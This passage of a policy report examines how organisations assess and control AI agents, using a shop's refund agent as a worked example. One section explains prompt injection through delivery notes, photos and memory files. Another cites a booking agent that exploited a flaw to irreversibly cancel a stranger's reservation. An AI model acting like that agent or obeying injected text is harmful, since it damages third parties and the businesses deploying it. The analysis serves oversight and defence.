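Much of Liu's evidence is about how well agents work. In one experiment, researchers put GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in a loop that let it revise its work repeatedly. Its score on a set of programming tasks rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the newer GPT-4 achieved without the loop. Both models are long out of date, but Liu also cites a recent benchmark, WildClawBench, in which results vary when only the harness changes and the tasks and files stay the same.

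These experiments suggest that a developer who tests a model without tools may underestimate what it can do once someone else adds tools. For example, a customer-service firm could build a capable agent from a model that looked unremarkable in the developer's tests. The experiments do not measure safety directly.

### What the rest of the system adds

Besides an agent's model and the parts connected to it, the eight organisations consider the setting in which it works, Russo and Choi report. In the shop, any part of the system could cause trouble even if the model had done well in its tests:

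| Part of the system | In the shop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order search, parcel tracking, refund command | The refund command accepts any amount, so one misplaced decimal point turns £45.00 into £4,500 |
| Data | Orders, addresses and past messages | The agent can open every customer's record and gives one customer's address to another |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps between conversations | A false note that a customer is always entitled to refunds affects every later claim |
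| Connected systems | The courier, the payment provider, email | The courier wrongly marks a vanload of parcels as lost, and the agent refunds them all |
| Workflow | The path from complaint to payment to accounts | Staff assume that the agent checks for fraud, while its designers assumed that staff would |
| Environment | Customers, fraudsters, the Christmas rush | Somebody discovers a form of words that gets a refund and posts it online |

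The same model, with the same score, can pose a small risk in one shop and a large one in another. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and the model wrongly approves one in every 100, or ten a day. If the refund command can only return the price of the order, and the average order costs £40, the shop loses about £400 a day. If the command accepts any amount up to £5,000, the daily loss could reach £50,000.

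Errors also build up over a series of actions, which Liu lists among the ways that harnesses fail. Suppose the refund agent takes five steps to settle a claim and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, the agent completes only about 95% of claims without a mistake. With 1,000 claims a day, about 49 would contain at least one error. An assessor who tested each step separately would find a 1% error rate at each and might overlook the higher rate for whole claims.

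Liu compiled the list from published research, technical documentation and the code of existing agents. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but it does not show how often each failure occurs in ordinary business use.

### Threat modelling, architecture review and workflow analysis

Russo and Choi say these organisations examine a system through system-level threat modelling, architecture reviews and workflow analysis. They also mention governance processes for evaluating how the parts work together. The steps below follow common practice in security and software engineering, and the organisations may have their own versions.

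In threat modelling, the assessors think like an attacker. For the whole refund system, they would:

1. List what is worth protecting, such as the shop's money and its customers' addresses.
2. List who might want it and what each of them can reach. A customer can send messages and photographs, a courier's employee can write delivery notes, and a former member of staff may still have a working password.
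3. Trace each route from something an attacker can reach to something the attacker wants. One route runs from a delivery note to the agent that reads it, then to the refund command and the payment.
4. Estimate how likely each route is to succeed and how much damage it would do.
5. Decide which routes to close first, and repeat the exercise whenever the system changes.

An assessor who tested only the model would not find the route through the delivery note unless they had thought to include delivery notes in the test. The route becomes obvious once somebody lists everything the agent reads.

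An architecture review examines the system's design and doesn't require anyone to attack it. The reviewers draw every component and connection, then record which account the agent uses for each connection and what that account permits. They compare these permissions with what the agent's job requires. The refund agent needs to return money to the card that paid for the order. If its account with the payment provider can also pay new recipients, the reviewers have found a permission it doesn't need.

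They would also ask where the system enforces each rule. A £500 limit on refunds might exist only in the model's instructions, in which case it holds only as long as the model follows them. If the payment system itself rejects refunds above £500, a mistake by the model cannot break the limit.

Workflow analysis follows a case from start to finish, including the steps that people handle. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel by chat at noon, hears nothing, and sends an email an hour later. The agent handles both messages that afternoon. It refunds the customer twice, because the order database updates only overnight and doesn't yet show the first refund when the agent checks again.

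Nobody attacked the system, the agent used only the permissions it needed, and the model reasoned correctly from what it could see. A threat model or a review of permissions could therefore easily miss the fault. Someone would find the fault by following the complaint through both channels and asking when the database updates. They might also ask what happens if the parcel turns up the next day, and whose job it is to recover the money.

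An organisation with one agent could do all three exercises without much difficulty, but one with agents in thousands of product releases could not do them by hand for every release. It would have to concentrate on the riskiest agents or reuse one assessment for many similar products, and a reused assessment can miss the one connection that makes a product different. Some of the organisations outside the eight may have assessed only the model for this reason.

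A shortage of suitable tests may be another reason. People interviewed for the OECD's *Agentic AI in Organisations* pointed to a lack of tools for evaluating agents, according to *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), a Korean summary on a forum for software developers. Realistic tests are also hard to build. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a joint exercise in which Singapore and several other governments tested agents. They learned that simulated tasks and tools need to be realistic, partly to avoid errors caused by the tools and partly because a model might otherwise detect the simulation. The shop would need to build a dummy payment system that behaves like the real one, including its delays and error messages.

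### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read. It works because a language model receives its own instructions and that material as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, if a courier's delivery note includes an instruction to approve a refund without further checks, a shop's AI agent may treat it as an order from the shop.

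An attacker can put a malicious instruction in a photograph of a damaged parcel, on a web page that the agent consults or in a document attached to an email, without talking to the agent directly. Liu describes the general problem as untrusted content entering the agent's working context, where the agent treats it as instruction. A related attack is to tamper with files that the agent keeps between sessions, so that one successful injection could affect its behaviour long after the original message has gone.

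Testing the model helps, since some models resist these attacks better than others. But even a model with a good score is at risk when attackers can keep trying. If a model ignores 99 out of 100 injected instructions, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The consequences depend on the rest of the system, so an attack that makes a chatbot give a foolish answer might make the refund agent send money.

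Besides the threat-modelling box, the OECD's form has a box for measures to contain prompt injection and "jailbreak" attempts, in which a user tries to persuade a system to break its rules. The box is in question 8, which covers security during testing. The OECD recommends this question only to model developers and application developers, although others may answer it. A shop that bought its agent could therefore skip the question, even though messages containing these attacks would arrive in the shop's own inbox.

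A company's answers to the OECD about prompt injection may also depend on whether a senior executive or the security team fills in the form. In a survey described in ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*, 65% of senior executives said their organisations had tools or processes for responding to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff. The survey question was about responding to attacks, not assessing them beforehand.

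### When agents deal with other agents

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with separate agents for complaints, fraud checks and payments, and each does well when tested separately. The shop reviews the complaints agent only lightly because it can't pay anybody itself, but it can ask the payments agent to pay. Anyone who deceives the complaints agent may therefore be able to use the payments agent's powers without communicating with it. Liu includes this kind of escalation among the risks of letting agents delegate work to one another.

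Agents can also rely on checks that none of them has made. The fraud agent might proceed as if the complaints agent had confirmed the customer's identity, while the complaints agent leaves that to the fraud agent. A tester who gave each agent perfect inputs would miss this problem. To find it, the shop would have to run all three together and track what each passes to the next.

The work of assessing interactions between agents grows quickly as agents are added. Three agents form three pairs, but ten form 45, and some faults only appear when more than two agents are involved. An organisation can reduce the number of pairs to assess by restricting which agents may communicate, though it first has to know which agents are connected.

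The shop has much less control over agents that belong to somebody else. A customer may send a personal AI agent to claim a refund, and that agent can rephrase a rejected claim dozens of times. The courier and the payment provider may have agents too. The shop cannot test any of these agents in advance and may not know which customers are using one. The Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study such encounters, and published the study as the first report of its new AI Safety Institute. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the report offers a framework for managing the risks when agents interact across organisations, including with the agents of unknown parties.

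An outside agent can do damage without any hostile instruction. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software, describes an agent that was trying to improve its user's place in a list of bookings. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. It used this flaw to cancel the reservation of the person at the top of the list and move its own user up. The cancellation could not be undone. The weakness was in the booking system, so a test of the booking company's own AI models would not have revealed it. This is a single case from a vendor's newsletter and does not show how common such behaviour is.

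The shop's system-level assessment should therefore cover what other people's agents could do with its website and refund process. Question 2 has a box for risks from interacting agents, but a firm with one agent could easily assume that the box is for companies with several. If the firm's customers use agents, it also has interactions to assess.

### Who can assess the whole system?

The model's developer can test the model in depth but has probably never seen the shop's order database. The firm that built the customer-service product knows how the tools work, but not which permissions each client will switch on. The shop knows its own staff, data and refund rules, but may have little information about how the model behaves under attack.

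Two companies' reports from 2025, before the OECD asked about agents, show some of this difference. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a scorecard for several categories of risk. In each category, the company rates a model's capability and the risk that remains after safeguards. A model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. This suits a developer whose models go into many products, because a dangerous capability is a concern in all of them. The scorecard would not reveal risks created by how one customer sets up its agent, such as a shop giving its agent an unlimited refund command.

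Salesforce's 2025 report bases risk assessment on how the product is used. Its business customers adapt its AI systems to their own needs, and the company argues that the most effective approach in this setting is for developers to comprehensively assess the harms they can reasonably foresee. This ties the assessment more closely to actual use, but Salesforce still has to predict what its customers will do. Its 2026 report on trusted AI gives more detail on how it reviews and tests agents, and describes a security framework of "shared responsibility". In the software industry, that phrase usually means that the supplier secures the product and the customer is responsible for how the product is set up and used.

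Both companies also completed version 2.0. Their 2025 answers are evidence of how they approached risk then, but do not establish whether either company is among the eight with system-level assessments.

Dividing the work between companies can leave gaps. The OECD's cybersecurity questions include a box for organisations that delegate these responsibilities by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. A small shop may have good reason to tick it, since the provider has far more security staff. But the provider can't find the overnight delay in the shop's database unless the shop mentions it, and the contract may not require anyone to ask.

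A small organisation can still do a useful part of the assessment itself. Russo and Choi quote an unnamed micro-enterprise that examines each AI product for its "agentic surface" by looking at which connectors and tools the product can reach and "what it could do without human action". A connector is a link to another system, such as an email account or a customer database. This check needs no access to the model and no specialist laboratory, so a firm with fewer than ten employees could do it before buying a product.

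Applied to the refund agent, the check would show that the agent can read all orders, send emails and pay refunds without asking anyone. The shop would see at once that it should focus mostly on the refund command. It might also notice that the agent has an unneeded connector to the staff calendar. The check would probably miss the double refund, because a list of connectors does not show how often the order database updates.

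## What controls do organisations report placing on agents?

Item 14.A of the OECD's form covers limits on the actions an agent can take, human oversight, monitoring and logging. Question 13 covers emergency controls, and question 26 covers disclosure to users. Russo and Choi's figures for each control, and the gaps they identify, were unavailable at the time of writing, so this section does not include them. Several of the reporting companies have described their controls in other publications, but those descriptions do not show which boxes the companies ticked on the form.

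One refund request can pass through all of these controls. Suppose the online shop works like Firm B, whose agent pays refunds of up to £500 by itself and leaves larger ones, 20 of the day's 1,000, to an employee. At 10:02 one morning, a customer asks for a refund on a £620 coffee machine because the courier's tracking page lists the parcel as lost. The courier has mistakenly marked all 120 parcels on one van as lost, and the coffee machine is still on board.

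### Limits on what the agent can do

The shop sets these limits before the agent handles any requests. Other software then enforces them each time the agent tries to use a tool. For the coffee machine, they might work like this:

- Tool permissions let the agent read orders, check tracking records and request refunds, but not change prices or delete orders.
- An allowlist names the only outside systems the agent may contact, which are the courier's and the payment provider's. (A blocklist names forbidden systems and leaves the rest open.)
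- A scope limit ties the agent to this customer's order while it works on this request.
- The refund command returns money only to the card that paid, and never more than the price of the order.

The OECD's examples also include sandboxing, or running an agent in an isolated environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside. This suits an agent that writes software, because it can run a program there and throw away the result. The refund agent has to reach the real payment system to do its job, so the shop would use a sandbox mainly for testing. Question 8 has separate boxes for isolated test environments, but a company that ticks them may still run its agents without a sandbox in daily use.

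Limits of this kind are prominent in guidance on agents. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first is least privilege, which in computer security means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Inria (2026), the French national research institute for digital science, recommends sandboxes, access controls for external tools and "policy layers", usually software that checks each of the agent's requests against a set of rules.

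These checks take a fraction of a second and need no staff while the agent is working. People still have to set them up and handle exceptions. For example, a customer whose card has expired needs the refund sent elsewhere, which the agent cannot do. If 30 of the day's 1,000 refunds fall outside the rules and each takes an employee five minutes, the shop spends two and a half hours a day on them.

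A refund can also be within the limits and still be undeserved. The £620 would go to the right card, for the right order and at the right price, so it would pass every check above even though the parcel is not lost. Permissions also tend to accumulate. A shop might let its agent issue vouchers over Christmas and forget to withdraw the permission in January.

TechInformed's *What businesses must fix before letting AI agents act* recommends that small and medium-sized businesses settle three matters before an agent touches finance, sales, staff or customer-service systems: which data it can reach, which systems it can write to and which actions need a person. It also advises finding out which records are reliable enough for automation. That would help here because the courier's tracking record is the weak point. A shop that knew about the courier's mistakes could make the agent wait until a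 parcel had gone two days without a scan.

Small deployers often depend on the settings that come with a product. According to TechInformed, Anthropic says that Claude for Small Business keeps a company's existing permissions in place. This saves the owner from designing new access rules. But in a firm where three people share one account with full access, keeping the existing permissions would restrict the agent very little.

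Larger suppliers can set limits before a product reaches customers. In its 2026 financial year, Salesforce reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing capabilities before deployment. These figures cover AI in general, not only agents. For Agentforce, Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* emphasises "intentional design and system-level controls". A supplier can review the refund command, but the shop still chooses the £500 limit.

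Microsoft has reorganised its internal rules in a similar way, with a revised Responsible AI Standard that deals separately with models, platform services and applications, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). In the refund example, resistance to malicious instructions would belong mainly to the model, permission checks to the platform and the £500 limit to the application. Some developers' controls concern only the model. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a page that lists the Hiroshima Code of Conduct among related commitments, describes a tiered system for evaluating its models' capabilities. Like OpenAI's scorecard, this system does not cover how a particular shop sets up its agent.

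### Approval, escalation and interruption

Approval comes after the agent has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. At 10:03 the agent asks to refund £620. Because the amount is above £500, the software holds the payment and adds it to an employee's queue. The employee can approve the refund, refuse it or escalate it to somebody with more authority or knowledge. Interruption lets a person stop the agent in the middle of a task, whether or not the agent has asked for anything.

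Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that agents work with less oversight than chatbots, so they have more room to misread what a user wants. An approval step restores some oversight, but its value depends on what the reviewer can see. If the employee sees only the agent's summary, which lists the parcel as lost, the coffee machine refund looks correct. An employee who also saw that the van was still making deliveries would probably ring the courier.

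At five minutes each, the 20 large refunds take 100 minutes of staff time a day. If the shop lowered its limit to £100 and 150 refunds a day were above it, checking them would take 12.5 hours, more than one full-time employee could do in a day. Customers would also wait longer, and anyone who wrote in the evening might hear nothing until morning.

The work could grow quickly. In a Salesforce analysis of businesses that use Agentforce and its other products, the average number of agent actions per account rose by 31% a month over 15 months (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). If the shop's approvals grew at that rate, its 20 a day would become about 500 after a year, and checking them would take more than 42 hours of staff time a day. That is an extreme case, since many of the actions may be simple look-ups that need no approval, and growth from a low starting point rarely lasts. But a firm whose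 use of agents is growing at anything like this rate will have to raise its limits, hire reviewers or give each request less attention.

Reviewers are then more likely to approve actions out of habit, especially when mistakes are rare. If 1% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 a day will see a wrong one about once a week. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem in Claude Code, its coding agent. In an option called Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits a whole plan upfront instead of approving each action, according to a summary of Anthropic's approach by Blockchain News, a cryptocurrency news site.

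Reviewing a plan lets the user see how the steps fit together, but it works less well when the agent learns something important while carrying it out. For the coffee machine, the plan would be to check the order, check the courier's record and pay the refund. An employee could sensibly approve that plan at 10:02 and would not be asked again when the courier's record turned out to be wrong.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic also acknowledges that oversight becomes harder when several copies of Claude, which the company calls subagents, work on parts of a task at the same time. A user who has approved the overall plan may not see how each subagent carries out its part.

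An agent can also stop and ask for help without a rule that forces it to. In an Anthropic study of how people use its agents, Claude stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Blockchain News. The main reasons on each side were:

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer the user a choice between approaches | 35% of its pauses |
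| Claude | To gather diagnostic information | 21% of its pauses |
| Claude | To clarify a vague request | 13% of its pauses |
| The user | To supply missing technical context | 32% of interruptions |
| The user | Because Claude was slow or doing too much | 17% of interruptions |

Such pauses can save a reviewer a lot of work by directing attention to the cases where the model is uncertain. They can't replace a fixed rule because, as the researchers cautioned, Claude may not always stop at the right moments. In the shop, the model might be quite sure that the coffee machine is lost because the courier's record lists it as lost, but the £500 rule still holds the payment. The figures also show that people often interrupt for ordinary reasons, so frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that a company's agent is dangerous.

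If its agent asks questions when unsure, an organisation might count that as an escalation path and tick the human oversight box in 14.A on that basis alone. The counts would be more useful if the questionnaire treated interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, as Singapore AISI does.

### Where companies ask for human approval

The published rules of Anthropic and Salesforce differ in what they make a person check:

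| Product | What needs approval | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in Plan Mode | The whole plan, before work starts | The user |
| Claude for Small Business | Sensitive actions, before the agent takes them | The business that uses it |
| Salesforce's AI services | Individual medical, legal or financial advice, before it reaches the end user | A qualified professional |

The Salesforce rule comes from its acceptable use policy, so it covers what customers do with the company's products. Whether it applies depends on the subject of the advice, and it requires a reviewer with the right qualifications. Russo and Choi found agents being used in healthcare and legal research, where a mistake can do serious harm even if the system only produces text. For example, a patient might stop taking a medicine because of wrong advice.

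The three rules would treat the £620 refund differently. With plan approval, an employee would agree to the steps at 10:02, before the agent had looked anything up. With approval for sensitive actions, the employee would decide at 10:03, with the order and tracking record available, but only if the product classed a refund as sensitive. The Salesforce rule would not require approval, because a refund is not medical, legal or financial advice, so a shop using Salesforce's products would need its own rule for large payments.

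These differences in controls don't make one company stricter than another overall. Claude Code's users are often programmers who can judge a technical plan, while patients usually cannot judge medical advice. A fair comparison would be between companies whose agents do the same job, such as two shops that use agents to handle refunds.

The amount of money is an easy trigger for approval because software can check it exactly, but whether an action can be undone may matter more. A shop can correct a mistaken note on an order in seconds, but it may never recover a refund once the customer has spent the money. It might let the agent edit orders without approval but require approval for any payment to a new account, however small.

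### Monitoring

Monitoring takes place while the agent works or shortly afterwards. The OECD's examples are anomaly detection (looking for behaviour that differs from the usual pattern) and monitoring how several agents interact.

By 10:31 the agent has refunded 30 other customers whose parcels are on the same van, at about one a minute. Each refund is below £500, so no employee has seen any of them. The shop normally makes about five refunds an hour for lost parcels, and its monitoring software alerts the manager when the number reaches 30. The manager reads the alert and acts at 10:41, after the agent has paid ten more. At an average of £40 each, the 40 refunds have cost £1,600. Without the alert, refunds for all 119 other parcels would have cost £4,760.

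With the threshold at ten refunds an hour, the alert would have come at 10:11. If the manager had again taken ten minutes, the loss would have been about £800. But the lower threshold would produce more false alarms, for instance after a bank holiday, when customers report several days' missing parcels at once.

False alarms are a bigger problem when software examines each refund separately. Suppose ten of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. It would produce about 29 alerts, and nine of them would be genuine. An employee who finds that about two in three alerts are false may begin to ignore them, just as a reviewer with too many approvals might.

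The shop could instead have an employee check a random sample of refunds after payment. This takes little time, but a small sample misses many errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a daily sample of 20 would include a wrong one on only about 18% of days. Sampling is therefore better for measuring the agent's error rate over several months than for catching each day's mistakes.

If the shop used separate agents for complaints, fraud checks and payments, it could also monitor the messages between them. It could then see a sudden rise in requests from the complaints agent to the payments agent before it paid out the money. The free-text answers to the follow-up in question 2 should be more informative about this than the box in 14.A.

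Alerts also help little when nobody is available to respond. If the courier had made its mistake at midnight and the manager had read the alert at nine, the agent could have paid all 119 refunds. A shop that cannot afford night staff could set the software to suspend refunds automatically at the threshold, but a false alarm would then make honest customers wait until morning.

### Emergency controls

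Question 13 gives three examples of emergency controls for agents. In the shop, they would have different effects:

| Emergency control | What the manager does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting a sequence of actions | Stops the requests that the agent is working on | New requests, which start new sequences |
| Overriding a tool permission | Switches off the refund command | Order searches, tracking and replies to customers |
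| Withdrawing delegated authority | Cancels the agent's right to spend the shop's money | Work that involves no spending |

At 10:41 the manager switches off the refund command. Interrupting the current requests would not be enough, because another customer from the same van would write in a minute later. Withdrawing the agent's authority to spend would also work, but the shop would have to set it up again with the payment provider. That step makes more sense if the manager suspects somebody has taken control of the agent, or if several agents share the authority and the manager does not know which one is at fault.

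The coffee machine request is still in the approval queue, so the shop has lost nothing on it. At 11:15 the courier confirms that all the parcels are safe. An employee refuses the £620 refund at 11:20, and the manager switches the refund command back on at 11:30. At a normal rate of 100 refunds an hour, the stop has delayed about 80 customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the van. A manager who expects complaints about such delays may hesitate to use the control.

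Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause new errors. If the manager interrupted the agent after it had paid a refund but before it had marked the order as refunded, the agent might pay again when it restarted. The software should therefore either finish the current step or undo it before stopping. Stopping the agent also doesn't recover refunds it has already paid. The shop still has to contact 40 customers who will receive both their money and their parcels.

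Inria recommends testing control mechanisms regularly to keep intervention procedures effective and operators prepared. The shop could run a monthly test with a dummy claim, timing how long it takes to switch off the refund command and checking that whoever is on duty has permission to do so. A test might reveal that only the manager has the password, so no one could switch off the command while the manager is on holiday.

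Stopping an agent is harder when its work involves several companies. In a passage mainly about energy use, Inria warns that uncontrolled chains of actions are harder to detect and resolve in systems spread across cloud services and external tools. The shop can switch off its own refund command, but if its agent has already filed 40 compensation claims with the courier, the courier's system will keep processing them.

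The box in question 13 joins its three examples with "or", so an organisation with only one of them can tick it. A stop button could also count as an "interruption interface" under 14.A. The totals for the two boxes will therefore overlap, and adding them would count some organisations twice.

### Logging

A log doesn't prevent anything, but it lets people find out afterwards what the agent did and put it right. For the coffee machine, the log might read:

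| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Customer reports missing parcel, order value £620 |
| 10:02 | Agent reads order; permission check passed |
| 10:03 | Agent reads courier record; status "lost" |
| 10:03 | Agent requests refund of £620; on hold, above £500 limit |
| 10:41 | Manager switches off refund command |
| 11:15 | Courier corrects status to "out for delivery" |
| 11:20 | Employee refuses refund |
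| 11:21 | Agent sends customer new delivery time |

The entry for the courier's record is especially useful because it preserves the status the agent saw at 10:03, which the courier later changed. If the log held only the agent's actions, an investigator would see a request to refund a parcel that was out for delivery and might blame the model. The shop would also use the same entry in the other customers' logs to identify the 40 refunds it needs to recover.

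The log should also record which agent acted and on whose authority. If the shop's agents and staff all used one account with the payment provider, nobody could tell from the provider's records whether an agent or an employee had issued a refund. Singapore AISI has separate principles for traceable identity and auditability and places both in the design and development stage. That is sensible because an organisation cannot go back and record what an agent read before logging began.

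Storing logs costs little, but reading them takes a lot of time. If each of the shop's 1,000 daily requests takes five steps, the log grows by 5,000 entries a day, or about 1.8 million a year. Most organisations will read a log only after something has gone wrong. That is a good reason for 14.A to list logging and monitoring separately, whereas question 11.B combines them in one box for AI systems in general.

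Logs also contain personal data, such as customers' addresses and complaints. A shop that keeps all its logs for ten years has good evidence and a large privacy risk. Question 10, on privacy, includes a box for suppliers that let business customers adjust settings such as logging and data retention. A supplier could honestly tick that box and the logging box in 14.A while some of its customers keep very few logs.

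Investigators need to treat an agent's explanation of its own action with care, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a refund that does not match what led to it. They can rely more on log entries that other software writes, such as records of the permission check and the hold on the payment.

Of the four categories in 14.A, logging probably requires the least new work, since most business software already keeps some records, so I would expect a high count for it. Readers would learn more from knowing whether the logs include the information the agent used, how long the organisation keeps them and who looks at them.

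### Telling users that an agent is acting for them

Customers cannot tell from a general notice that a company uses AI whether the system can act on their behalf, so the separate box in question 26 is useful. When the customer writes at 10:02, the shop could explain that an AI agent will handle the claim and can request a refund. A minute later, it could add that the refund is waiting for an employee. In the 11:21 message with the new delivery time, it could say who refused the refund and how to object.

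The timing of disclosure matters most when an action is hard to undo. Suppose the agent could also order a replacement and charge the customer for faster delivery. If it told the customer only afterwards, they would know about the charge but would have had no chance to refuse it. The box in question 26 covers disclosure at either time, since it does not mention consent.

Disclosure costs little money, but it takes up the customer's attention. If the agent reported every order search and permission check, the customer would soon stop reading and might miss a message about a charge. A shop could have the agent report only actions that spend money, share personal data or change an order.

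Question 26 covers only end users, not other people who deal with an agent. If the customer's own AI agent had written the complaint, the shop, not the customer, would be unaware that AI was involved. This may become more common with agents that operate a web browser. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) puts these in a separate category from chat and enterprise agents. A browser agent's developer could tick the box by keeping its user fully informed, even if the shops the agent visits cannot tell it from a human customer.

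In the optional follow-up, 26.A, organisations can explain whether their ways of informing users are planned, in testing or limited to certain products. Some ticked answers may therefore refer to notices that few users have seen so far.

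## How do the reports compare with other evidence?

Two other studies from 2026 cover many of the same topics as the 31 reports. In one, the OECD interviewed people who build and run agents, and in the other, university researchers recorded what developers had published about 30 prominent agents. Neither study tested how the agents behave, so they can't show whether a reported control works. But they help show which of the OECD's December figures depend on who answered and what the form asked.

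### Interviews with 25 organisations

The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) came out on 15 September, 11 weeks before the December post. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), a post on the OECD's website, describes interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries. According to the Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황*, the OECD approached 74 organisations and interviewed the 25 (34%) that agreed in time. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers had a list of topics but could ask follow-up questions.

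Nine of the 25 organisations were Japanese and four were American. Nineteen were companies, four were public bodies, one was a university and one was the GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators. The study does not explain the large Japanese share, but according to the Korean summary, two of the study's four authors belong to the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI.

Eleven of the 25 are also among the 31 organisations that completed version 2.0 of the questionnaire: Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google (almost certainly), Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Salesforce and TELUS. Any agreement between the interviews and the reports may be partly because the same companies gave the same account in both.

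None of the organisations reported deploying agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy, according to Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama. Many used checkpoints, where an agent works alone up to a set point, then waits for a person to review or approve the next step. The Korean summary adds that organisations commonly required approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments or deleting data. Most deployments were in areas where tasks are clearly structured, people can check the results, and mistakes are reversible or do limited harm.

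The finding that none of the 25 organisations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Korean summary lists only 21 of them as deployers. The other four are the GSMA, a Japanese ministry, and Anthropic and Microsoft, which it lists only as developers. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of deployers, finding none would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to 13% of all deployers giving their agents unrestricted autonomy. "Unrestricted" is also an extreme standard. A shop that let its agent pay any refund up to £5,000 without approval could truthfully say that it had restricted the agent.

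Interviews can reveal more about such limits than forms. If a manager at Firm B said that people approve payments, an interviewer could ask which payments and learn about the £500 limit.

The interviews also distinguish between research, pilots and full deployment, which question 14 does not. For example, agents that combine market data, regulatory filings and internal risk models for analysts were mostly still pilots or experiments. A company with only a pilot like this could count among the 26 organisations with agents.

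But the study has no figures for how common each practice is. It describes its findings as illustrative, and it did not measure the benefits that organisations described or have them independently evaluated. Its interviews covered only organisations that were already studying or deploying agents, so it cannot show what share of all organisations use agents.

### Difficulties that the questionnaire could miss

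The practitioners described several difficulties, according to the Korean summary: too few tools for evaluating agents, security threats such as prompt injection, unclear responsibility between organisations, and weaker performance in languages other than English. A questionnaire about existing practices is likely to miss most of these, because it usually has no place for organisations to report what they have tried and failed to do.

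The shortage of evaluation tools is a good example. The form has a field for the tools an organisation uses, but none of the ten items on agents covers tools it needs and cannot get. A company that wants to test its agents but cannot find a suitable test therefore leaves that field blank, as does a company that has never considered testing.

Unclear responsibility is even harder to detect, because each report covers only one organisation. Suppose the shop's supplier assumes that the shop checks delivery notes for malicious instructions, and the shop assumes that the supplier does. Both could report their own controls accurately, and a reader would have to compare the two reports to notice that nobody checks the notes. The shop may not have filed a report at all.

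*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examines agents from outside the companies that make them, found the same problem. One of its case studies is HubSpot Breeze, which lets businesses set up agents by filling in templates. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use an agent, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model. HubSpot's documentation emphasises compliance with security and privacy standards, but the company leaves agent-specific safeguards largely to the customer.

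The language an agent works in affects both its cost and its accuracy. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Many languages need more tokens than English to express the same content, and practitioners called this extra cost a "tokenisation tax". If a complaint needed twice as many tokens in another language, the shop would pay about twice as much for its agent to read it, and might pay again at each later step if the agent had to reread the conversation.

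Small differences in accuracy also add up over the five steps of a refund claim. If the agent's accuracy at each step fell from 99% in English to 97% in another language, claims with an error would rise from about 49 to about 141 in every 1,000.

The ten items on agents include nothing about language. Twenty of the 31 reporting organisations come from countries where English is not the main language, so many of them probably had something to say about it. If the full analysis contains little about language, the more likely reason is which questions were asked, not which organisations reported.

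The questionnaire covers security much better, with boxes for threat modelling and prompt injection, but these record precautions rather than attacks. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they examined. The eight include products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which reported to the OECD. Security researchers probably spend more time on well-known products, so this finding doesn't show that these are less secure than others. But it does show that a company can have security precautions to report and still have a product with known weaknesses.

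### What developers publish about their agents

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) described the first edition of *The AI Agent Index*, from February 2025, as the first public database of deployed agentic systems. They found that developers generally gave plenty of information about what their systems could do but little about safety and risk management.

The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (February 2026), covers fewer agents in more detail. It also appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Because the researchers changed the selection rules and most of the questions, comparing the two editions does not show whether disclosure has improved.

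Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things outside the conversation and handle a range of tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. In addition, either the agent had to attract substantial public interest, or its developer had to be prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

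Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using public information up to 31 December 2025. At least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including safeguards, evaluations and testing by outsiders. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents (56%), compared with 8% of entries in all other fields.

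| Finding in the AI Agent Index | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| A safety document specific to the agent | 4 |

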